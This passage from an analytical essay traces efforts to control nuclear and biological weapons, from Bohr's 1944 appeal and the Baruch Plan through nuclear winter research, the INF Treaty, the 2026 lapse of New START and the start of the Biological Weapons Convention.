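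Bohr made his case to Roosevelt and Churchill, and both rejected it. In September 1944 they signed a short agreement at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) gives the text, which uses the British code name for the project. They wrote that the idea of telling the world about the bomb, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians.

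Probably not everyone around Roosevelt understood what Bohr had proposed. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, described a White House meeting held three days later. Roosevelt wanted to know how much Bohr had learned and whether he could be trusted. Bush believed that Bohr's ideas included using the bomb as a threat against Germany and keeping it under American and British control after the war, which is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he didn't say so because Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell was in the room.

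Bohr's failure fits the view that humanity has no spokesman, since he held no office and needed a friend on the Supreme Court to arrange a meeting for him. But Bush did hold office, and his advice had no immediate effect either. That same month he and James Conant, another senior science official, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended a free exchange of scientific information and international inspection.

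### The Chicago scientists

In April 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, made the rival case to Stimson. He wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, "its future will be much safer" and world peace more likely. Groves treated the nation as the referent object and proposed to protect it by keeping that lead.

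Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, took the opposite view that June. They argued in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that secrecy would protect the country for only a few years. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The first Soviet test came four years later. They added that a larger arsenal would not help much, because an enemy who feared falling behind would be tempted to strike first.

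The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that if the United States instead used the bomb on Japan without warning, few countries would trust an American offer to abolish it. For international control, the report suggested starting with uranium. Inspectors at the mines could limit each country's ore to an amount too small for making bombs, or they could allow unlimited production and track every pound.

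The committee spoke for both the safety of the United States and the future of all other nations. It also told readers who thought international control was hopeless that the country should still delay revealing the bomb, to lengthen its lead before the arms race began. This was a sensible way to address war planners, but it put advice on winning an arms race into a plea on behalf of mankind.

The most important readers were Stimson and the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Stimson and his advisers found the recommendations unpersuasive. One of those advisers was J. Robert Oppenheimer, so the scientists did not all agree.

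Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach Truman directly. His first petition asked the President not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* records that this version drew 59 signatures and that he rewrote it to widen its support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), had 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed peace terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. It warned that if rival powers held such weapons without control, both American and foreign cities would be in constant danger of annihilation.

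Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's page on the *Szilard Petition*. An article from Indiana University quotes Szilard saying that he no longer expected to change the decision and wanted the scientists to go on record. In securitization theory, the petition was a securitizing move that never reached its audience, so it cannot show whether the audience would have accepted it.

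### From warning to official policy

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak openly, and by the end of 1945 they had formed several groups to campaign for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the recent war had made the public and officials unusually willing to consider radical ideas, and that the scientists' new fame got people to listen to them. In November Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that international control was essential. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, took up the idea after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. Stalin agreed in December to a UN Atomic Energy Commission. In January 1946 the General Assembly set it up and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments.

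The great powers had formally accepted the claim within six months of Hiroshima, but their own weapons programs suggest they did not really accept it. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash effort to build a bomb, and the United States kept making bombs throughout the negotiations.

The scientists also divided their attention between international control and a debate in Congress over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the historian Barton Bernstein, who judged that American scientists put far more effort into the domestic question in 1946 than into studying their country's plans for international control.

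Oppenheimer and four other consultants wrote the most detailed of those plans for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the consultants, and *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants thought inspection alone would not work, because an inspector at a nationally owned uranium plant would have to judge what the owners intended to do with its output. They therefore proposed that a UN authority own all the mines and all the dangerous plants. Any such plant in other hands would be a violation, whatever its owners said it was for.

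The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the system collapsed. A government could still seize the plants on its soil, but everyone would see it and have time to respond before it had a bomb. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages. The consultants believed that the authority could "denature" fuel for power stations so that nobody could use it in weapons, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not possible.

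### The American and Soviet plans

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not agree to eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), has all the parts of a humanity securitization. He addressed his listeners as fellow citizens of the world and told them to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". As a way out, he proposed measures that no state had ever accepted. But he also said that no country would "relinquish any winning weapons" in return for words alone. The speech therefore contains both narratives that Sears contrasts.

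Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. The table compares the two plans, and its last row is an inference from the others.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An international authority owns or manages all dangerous activities | No international ownership |
| Inspection | The authority's staff have access to every country, and a survey of uranium and thorium comes early | A committee under the Security Council checks that states keep to the agreement; from November 1946, permanent inspection bodies, also within the Council's system |
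| Sanctions | Swift and certain punishment for listed offenses, such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant | Violation is a crime against humanity, but each state sets the penalties in its own law |
| Veto | No veto to protect violators | The veto applies to all atomic matters |
| Order of disarmament | Control first; the United States gives up its bombs once the system is working | Ban first; states destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
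| If the plan collapses halfway | The United States still has its bombs and has learned where Soviet uranium is | The United States has lost its bombs, and the Soviet Union has kept most of its secrets |

The last row matters most, because each plan put nearly all the early risk on the other side. Zaidi and Dafoe say the American stages contained a hidden veto, since Washington could stop partway without losing much. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint at the time, saying that the Soviets had only "two cards", American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. The Soviet plan was just as lopsided, since it would have required the United States to destroy its arsenal within months and then trust a control system over which Moscow had a veto.

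The quarrel over the veto got more attention than it deserved. Baruch was right that under the UN Charter a great power caught making bombs could block its own punishment. But the only real penalty for a great power was the threat of war, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, and a vote in the Security Council could not prevent that. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's veto clause "unrealistic", but he kept to it.

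The Soviet position on inspection moved during the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved two days later, adding that control of atomic energy, unlike control of arms reductions, should be permanent. The proposal narrowed the gap in principle, but the inspectors would still have worked within a Council where Moscow had a veto.

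On 30 December, ten members of the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote ended the plan's chances because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. According to a US Energy Department history on OSTI, the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

By January 1952 the Soviet delegation was proposing that a ban and international control take effect at the same time, according to an American chronology posted by ICAAD. This met part of the old American objection, although the Soviets still wanted to limit the inspectors' right to interfere. By then the American stockpile had grown from fewer than twenty bombs in 1947 to well over a hundred, and the Soviet Union had bombs of its own.

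### Was agreement ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. By the middle of 1946, they write, the American administration had lost what hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government was doing the same, and also hoped to learn about the American program. American planners wanted the bomb to protect Western Europe as their conventional forces shrank. Groves and others thought that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to catch up for many years, so they saw little reason to give up the American lead.

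Historians disagree even about whether Baruch meant his plan to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one view that he designed it as propaganda, but they think it more likely that he wanted to be seen as its author, protect private industry and limit the danger to the United States if the Soviets cheated.

The best evidence on the Soviet side is also ambiguous. The Wilson Center account quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. If Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, no treaty could have satisfied both sides. But if he wanted it because he was sure that Truman would keep his, each leader wanted the weapon out of fear of the other, and a credible American offer might have made a difference. The cables do not settle the matter, because Stalin could have approved permanent inspection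 either in the hope of an agreement or only to look reasonable at the UN. The Wilson Center account leans toward the view that he wanted to look reasonable, and the Soviet crash program to build a bomb supports it.

Drawing on recent work on arms control, Zaidi and Dafoe note that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it where every Soviet mine and reactor was. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, could have used that information to choose targets. Even if both governments had been sincere about international control, a Soviet leader who truly feared nuclear war could have refused inspectors for that reason alone.

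A missed chance for international control is more plausible in 1944 than in 1946. Bohr wanted to approach Stalin before the Soviet crash program began and before anyone had used the bomb. Soviet spies were already at work on the American project, so telling Stalin that it existed would have given away fairly little. But historians find that Stalin regarded scientific exchange as a way to extract secrets, and he opposed admitting foreign inspectors. An early approach would probably have failed too, but it would have had fewer downsides than most of what the Allies tried later, and it might have revealed something about Stalin's intentions while the Allies could still act on it.

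### The scientists change their audience

The hydrogen bomb revived the public campaign. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radioactive fallout, and people far from any battlefield began to worry about fallout from tests. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, one of the four writers whom van Munster and Sylvest call nuclear realists, presented a manifesto in London. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death, and nine others, nearly all scientists, had also signed. The signatories came from both sides of the Cold War and said they spoke as members of a species whose survival was in doubt, not for any nation or creed. They asked governments to renounce war and scientists to meet and assess the danger.

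Governments did not renounce war, but in July 1957 twenty-two scientists, including Americans and Soviets, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at the expense of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. The Pugwash conferences that followed were private. Participants came as individuals, and officials at home listened to many of them.

Scientists had good reasons to move from public alarm to private talks. A public appeal could frighten voters in Britain or America, but Soviet citizens could not vote their government out, and people in the West could easily dismiss a peace campaign as helping the communists. Private talks allowed a Soviet physicist, who could hardly criticize his government in a newspaper, to bring home a foreign colleague's idea and explain it to a minister. Bohr had made a similar suggestion to Roosevelt in 1944, saying that friendships between scientists might allow preliminary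 contact without committing anyone. But scientists who depend on access to officials have reason to propose what officials might accept, and the talks soon moved from abolishing war to narrower questions about seismographs.

The test ban is the usual example of Pugwash's influence. After 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests, and inspection was again the main obstacle. Underground explosions can resemble earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send teams to suspicious sites. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic recording stations that would reduce the need for visits. That December the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans reduced their demand to seven inspections but would not go lower.

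An idea that scientists had worked out in private reached a head of government within months, and he put it into an official offer. But the three governments did not adopt it. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, and it permitted underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and public anger over fallout gave them another reason to act. Either might have produced the same treaty without Pugwash, though the conferences probably helped officials on each side to understand the other's technical arguments. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

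### Which explanation fits best

The view that humanity has no one to speak for it explains why efforts at international control failed in 1944 better than it explains why they failed in 1946. By 1946, an official of the world's strongest government was making humanity's case before a body set up to hear it. Defenders of the view can still argue that no authority could have punished a great power that cheated. But that mattered so much because the American and Soviet governments expected each other to cheat.

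Lock-in explains little about the first attempt at international control, because there was little to protect. Rendall's point about early disagreement over the danger fits better, since Groves and others who expected a long American monopoly on the bomb saw no urgent need to end it.

Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union best fits the failure to agree on international control, especially the dispute over inspection. The plans of 1946 would have opened the Soviet Union to foreign inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 succeeded after the governments dropped the idea of inspections on each other's soil, although they were still enemies. The rivalry explanation leaves open whether the leaders feared the bomb but distrusted each other, or never feared it enough to want international control.

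Archival evidence could help settle that. The instructions Molotov's delegation received in November 1946 might show how inspection was supposed to work. If Soviet officials had begun to decide which plants inspectors could visit, or if the people running the bomb program had protested, somebody took the offer seriously. If no such papers exist, the offer was probably for show. American records could show whether Truman or Baruch ever drafted a fallback, such as destroying some bombs at the start in exchange for early access to Soviet mines. A record of what Stalin said privately about the danger of nuclear war before he had a bomb would be more useful than any of these. Historians have so far found little sign that the bomb's destructive power frightened him.

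## Whether fear of nuclear war moved the rival powers to restraint

In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It recognizes only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear sites. In return, the five nuclear powers promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

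Fear of nuclear war played some part in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear states by 1975. But the treaty also preserved the superpowers' own position. It kept the bomb from West Germany, which mattered a great deal to Moscow, and did not require either superpower to dismantle any warheads. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, so the treaty may well have slowed their spread. Its promise of negotiations on disarmament achieved much less at first. The world had roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 and about 70,300 at the peak in 1986.

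After 1986 the number of nuclear warheads began to fall, and the two governments that had built nearly all of them destroyed most of them. This is the strongest evidence that a warning on behalf of humanity can move great powers to restraint, but several other changes in the same few years may also explain the cuts.

### The freeze campaign

In 1980 the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was easy to explain and applied equally to both sides. In June 1982 between 700,000 and a million people rallied for it in New York. That autumn ten states held votes on a freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. In Western Europe, hundreds of thousands of people marched against NATO's plan to install new American missiles there.

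Congress was less enthusiastic. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed a weakened one by 278 to 149 the following May. The Senate rejected it that October by 58 to 40. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze because he thought it would preserve a Soviet advantage, and he won 49 of 50 states in the 1984 election. NATO began installing its missiles on schedule. In Paul Roe's terms, the campaign won moral support but very little formal support.

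The protests' indirect effects are harder to measure. In November 1981, as the European protests grew, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of similar range. Protest therefore helped to bring about a disarmament proposal, though some of Reagan's officials liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse it, which Moscow did.

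### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper on nuclear winter in the journal *Science*. They listed imagined nuclear wars and estimated what each would burn, how much smoke would rise and how high. They then used a computer model of the atmosphere to calculate how much sunlight the smoke would block.

In the main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war put about 225 million tonnes of smoke into the air, and average temperatures over land fell from 13 °C to about −23 °C within weeks. The most surprising result was that a much smaller war, with 100 megatons dropped on city centers, made the land almost as cold because cities contain so much to burn. Sagan concluded that there was a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads worldwide, and that governments should reduce their arsenals below it.

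The model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no winds, seasons or oceans. Because oceans hold much heat, its authors expected milder effects near coasts. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a three-dimensional model produced summer cooling only about a third as great, which some called "nuclear autumn". They thought human extinction was very unlikely, but did not think the same of harvest failures. Other scientists objected that Sagan had announced the findings in a Sunday magazine before *Science* published them. He also damaged his credibility in 1991 by predicting that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt the climate across much of Asia, but the smoke stayed too low to do so.

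Later models revived much of the original concern. Alan Robock and colleagues found in 2007 that 150 million tonnes of soot would lower the average global temperature by 7 to 8 °C, and that about half of this cooling would remain after ten years. In 1983 modelers had expected the smoke to clear much sooner. A 2022 paper in *Nature Food* modeled the effects of the same amount of soot on crops and fisheries, and estimated that more than five billion people could starve. A 2025 crop study estimated that world maize production would fall by 7 percent after a regional war and by 80 percent after the largest war modeled.

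All of these results depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, which experts still dispute. In 2018 a team from Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise that high to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that the team had modeled a suburb with little to burn. The US National Academies reviewed the subject in 2025 and found large gaps in what is known about how cities would burn and how high the smoke would go. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war, which Britain, France and Russia voted against creating, is due to report in 2027.

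Accepting the science of nuclear winter also did not commit a government to a particular policy. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible and argued that this threat to humanity made the existing national strategy of deterrence and missile defense more important.

### From Geneva to the 1987 treaty

Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. They declared in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither side would seek military superiority. They also supported the idea of halving their nuclear arms. The following October, in Reykjavik, they came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. They failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile defense program to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

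In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any agreement on intermediate-range missiles also limit missile defense. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, which was essentially the zero option of 1981. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, although in 1946 the Soviet government had rejected foreign inspection on anything like the terms the Americans wanted.

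The treaty covered only about 4 percent of the two arsenals, and it let each side remove the warheads before destroying the missiles. Most of the fall in warheads came later, through the strategic arms treaty of 1991, the two presidents' promises that autumn, and the retirement of old weapons after the Soviet Union dissolved. By January 2025 the world had 12,241 warheads, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is about 83 percent below the peak.

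### What moved the two leaders

Reagan used the Geneva sentence in a radio talk in April 1982, before the 1984 State of the Union address to which *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) traces it. In the same talk, he told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. The talk came more than a year before the nuclear winter paper and almost three years before Gorbachev took office, so neither can have prompted the sentence. The protests could have, but Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons, so they probably just gave him a reason to say in public what he already believed.

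Reagan became more worried about nuclear war in the autumn of 1983. After watching *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, he wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In November, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer might hide a real attack. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were truly afraid of the United States. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that his policy changed at this point, more than a year before Gorbachev took power.

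Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a newspaper interview in February 1985. He recalled that a volcano had once brought snow in July, and asked what a nuclear war would do if one volcano could do that. But the historian Lawrence Badash, who wrote a book on nuclear winter, found little sign that the idea changed American policy.

In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He said this long after the event, when it reflected well on him, but Soviet scientists had run their own models in the 1980s and some of his advisers knew the work. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 also affected him deeply, because the Soviet Union struggled to cope with the radiation from a single reactor.

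Gorbachev also had practical reasons for restraint. In October 1986 he told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, that the country would lose a new arms race because it was already near the limit of what it could do. He later compared NATO's Pershing missiles, which could reach Soviet territory in minutes, to a pistol held to his country's head. Many conservatives credit these missiles for the INF Treaty, rather than the people who marched against them. They have a point, because if the marchers had stopped the deployment, Reagan would have had less to trade.

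Strategic and economic pressure does not fully explain what Gorbachev did. Scrapping the missiles saved fairly little money, and he agreed to destroy more than twice as many as the Americans. He also accepted that Britain and France would keep their nuclear weapons, which earlier Soviet negotiators had wanted to count. A leader who expected an American attack would have found these terms very hard to accept. Gorbachev seems to have decided that the United States was unlikely to attack and that the weapons were the greater danger.

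Most historians agree that Gorbachev's arrival decided the timing of the INF Treaty, because the zero option had been available since 1981 and none of his predecessors had accepted it. They disagree more about how much Reagan and the protesters contributed. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement a large share of the credit, partly because its ideas reached Gorbachev through Western and Soviet scientists.

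This makes it hard to treat fear and the easing of rivalry as separate causes. Gorbachev eased the rivalry partly because he feared nuclear war, and the easing let both leaders act on their fear. As in the invented example of the two racing states, greater fear of a catastrophe made restraint worth the risk. But fear had this effect in 1987 only because both governments had leaders ready to act on it. In 1983 much of the public was just as frightened, yet the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks.

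### The same sentence, three times

In January 2022 the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes jointly repeated the Geneva statement. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine and raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and repeated the statement again. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text.

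| Date | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | The Soviet Union and the United States | Within about two years, a treaty that abolished a whole class of missile |
| January 2022 | Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States | The invasion of Ukraine a month later; in February 2023, Russia suspended its part in the last treaty limiting its arsenal |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and the United States | A promise of talks on nuclear risks, with no date |

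The three states that met in Shenzhen are the three that Sears counted as great powers. Their declaration would be the best evidence so far that they had accepted the danger to humanity, if a shared declaration were enough to show it. But it has only four points, one of them about refined petroleum, and unlike the Geneva statement it contains no promise to refrain from seeking superiority. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration announced no arms control talks and that Putin acknowledged it did not set ambitious goals. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) dismisses the nuclear line as a recycled vow. The Shenzhen text also names no war in progress, whereas the Reagan-Gorbachev summit statement of 1987, as Croucher notes, at least named the war in Afghanistan.

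It is too early to know what the promised talks will achieve. The 1985 Geneva summit also seemed for a while to have produced only words, but the two governments were already negotiating over specific weapons at the time.

### Arms control without limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Donald Trump ignored the offer and asked for a new treaty that would include China.

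According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), U.S. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate. The treaty left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China has more than 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each. China refuses to negotiate reductions while it is so far behind. Russia says that if the talks include China, they should also include Britain and France.

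The two governments agreed soon after the treaty expired that they needed talks quickly. But by August, a source told the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

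These positions fit Sears's condition about the distribution of power. In 1987 two roughly equal states were bargaining, and now there are three, one of them rising fast. A third state also makes it harder for a government to be confident that nobody else will race. Suppose it needs to be 71 percent sure, as in the earlier example. With two rivals that decide independently, it must be about 85 percent sure of each, because 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72.

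The NPT's members met for four weeks in April and May 2026 and, for the third review conference in a row, failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under international inspection. According to Geo News, negotiators had already removed a direct call for talks on a successor to New START.

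The 2026 NPT review conference failed to reach agreement, which its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider this a tragedy, РИА Новости reported in *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each broke down over a single regional issue, which suggests that most members still want the treaty. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted in AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), says that the treaty has strong rhetorical support but that its foundations are cracking because of the major powers. The treaty remains in force, but the countries that renounced nuclear weapons have less and less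 reason to believe the disarmament promise they received in return.

### The ban treaty

Many of those countries also sought a treaty banning nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) lists what it prohibits, including developing, possessing and threatening to use the weapons. Members must also help victims and clean up contaminated land. When its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

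South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them, presided over the conference. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told reporters that rising tensions made disarmament more urgent, but the nuclear states draw the opposite conclusion.

Lewis-Jones thinks such campaigns pursue the wrong goal. In his view, they try to desecuritize deterrence by making nuclear weapons seem less valuable and less legitimate, without securitizing humanity's survival in its place. This criticism only partly fits the ban treaty, because its members state in the preamble that the weapons have grave implications for human survival. They have no warheads to give up, however, so they cannot act on this claim. The treaty may slowly strengthen the stigma against the weapons, but so far it has not removed any from an arsenal.

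### Belief, action and danger

On the first test, the American and Soviet leaders accepted the claim for a few years in the 1980s. Reagan's diary and his words to the protesters are evidence of this independent of the treaty, which came later. But acceptance did not spread far within their governments. Military planners on both sides kept preparing for a large nuclear war, and Reagan's advisers and allies were horrified by how much he had been willing to give up at Reykjavik. Because acceptance depended so much on the two leaders, it could fade when they left office.

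The second test, whether the powers took extraordinary measures, gives a clearer result. It was extraordinary for two nuclear powers to destroy every missile of a certain range and to let the rival's inspectors live beside a missile plant. The NPT passes this test less easily, because its extraordinary demands fell on the states without nuclear weapons.

The number of warheads is the best available measure for the third test, and it fell a great deal. Sears counted nuclear winter among his partial successes, while Uchaev and Kvartalnov hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has ever succeeded. They disagree mostly about how much safety counts as success. A nuclear war in 2026 would probably kill fewer people than one in 1986, since there are far fewer warheads. But the largest war in the *Nature Food* study involved about 4,400 warheads, and the United States and Russia have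 nearly twice that many between them. They keep about 3,400 deployed, which is well above the threshold that Sagan proposed in 1983, and no treaty now prevents either country from deploying more.

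## Whether the ban on biological weapons was a success for humanity or for national interest

In April 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise never to make or keep biological weapons. It now has 189 members, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). Nathan Sears counted the treaty as a partial success, although the Soviet Union later broke it on a huge scale. The superpowers had failed to agree on abolishing the atomic bomb in 1946 and were still enemies in 1972, so the type of weapon may explain why they agreed this time.

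Biological weapons spread either disease-causing organisms or toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already forbade the use of germs and poison gas in war. But governments could still make and store both, and many reserved the right to use them if attacked with them first. The United States had signed the Protocol but not ratified it.

### Separating germs from gas

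In August 1968 Britain proposed at the disarmament conference in Geneva that governments ban biological weapons first and leave chemical weapons for later. Armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War and several still stored it, so a ban on chemical weapons would need inspections and probably years of negotiation. Few generals, by contrast, were relying on biological weapons. Britain had already abandoned its own and relied on nuclear weapons instead. Its draft treaty of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate reports that a country had used biological weapons.

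The Soviet Union argued that banning biological weapons alone would make chemical weapons look more acceptable. In September 1969 it and its allies presented a rival draft treaty that covered both.

### The American review

Melvin Laird, the American Secretary of Defense, had asked for a review of his country's program in April 1969. He expected growing public criticism, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). Thousands of sheep had died in Utah the year before, after the Army tested nerve gas nearby, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, wrote to Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, warning that his delegation would be in difficulty if the policy remained unsettled. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological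 Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarizes the letter.

Scientists had better access this time than in 1945. Leo Szilard's petition never reached President Truman, but the biologist Matthew Meselson had been Kissinger's colleague at Harvard and could send him papers directly. Meselson argued that biological weapons carried high risks and had little military use. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to Kissinger in October that a panel of scientists had recommended giving up all offensive work and destroying the stocks. He also advised extensive publicity to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy.

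On 30 October Kissinger chaired a meeting on the subject in the White House Situation Room. Officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other agencies attended, according to the minutes in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). The National Security Council staff had prepared a secret summary with four main options:

| Option | The staff's assessment | Who supported it |
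|---|---|---|
| Keep every kind of biological weapon | Unacceptable political costs and no military advantage to offset them | Nobody, except possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep only weapons that incapacitate | High political costs; useful at most for striking first at poorly equipped forces | Nobody, except possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for both offense and defense | High political costs and doubtful offensive use | Nobody, except possibly the Joint Chiefs |
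| Research for defense only | Sufficient, because the threat did not require an arsenal | Laird's office and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs |

The staff's reasoning was almost entirely military and political. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could confidently predict or confine the effects. Detecting an attack would take time, and a counterattack would take more time to make anyone ill. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably add nothing. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". They worried that a covert attack could kill a large part of the American population, but thought public health measures and better warning were the only possible protection.

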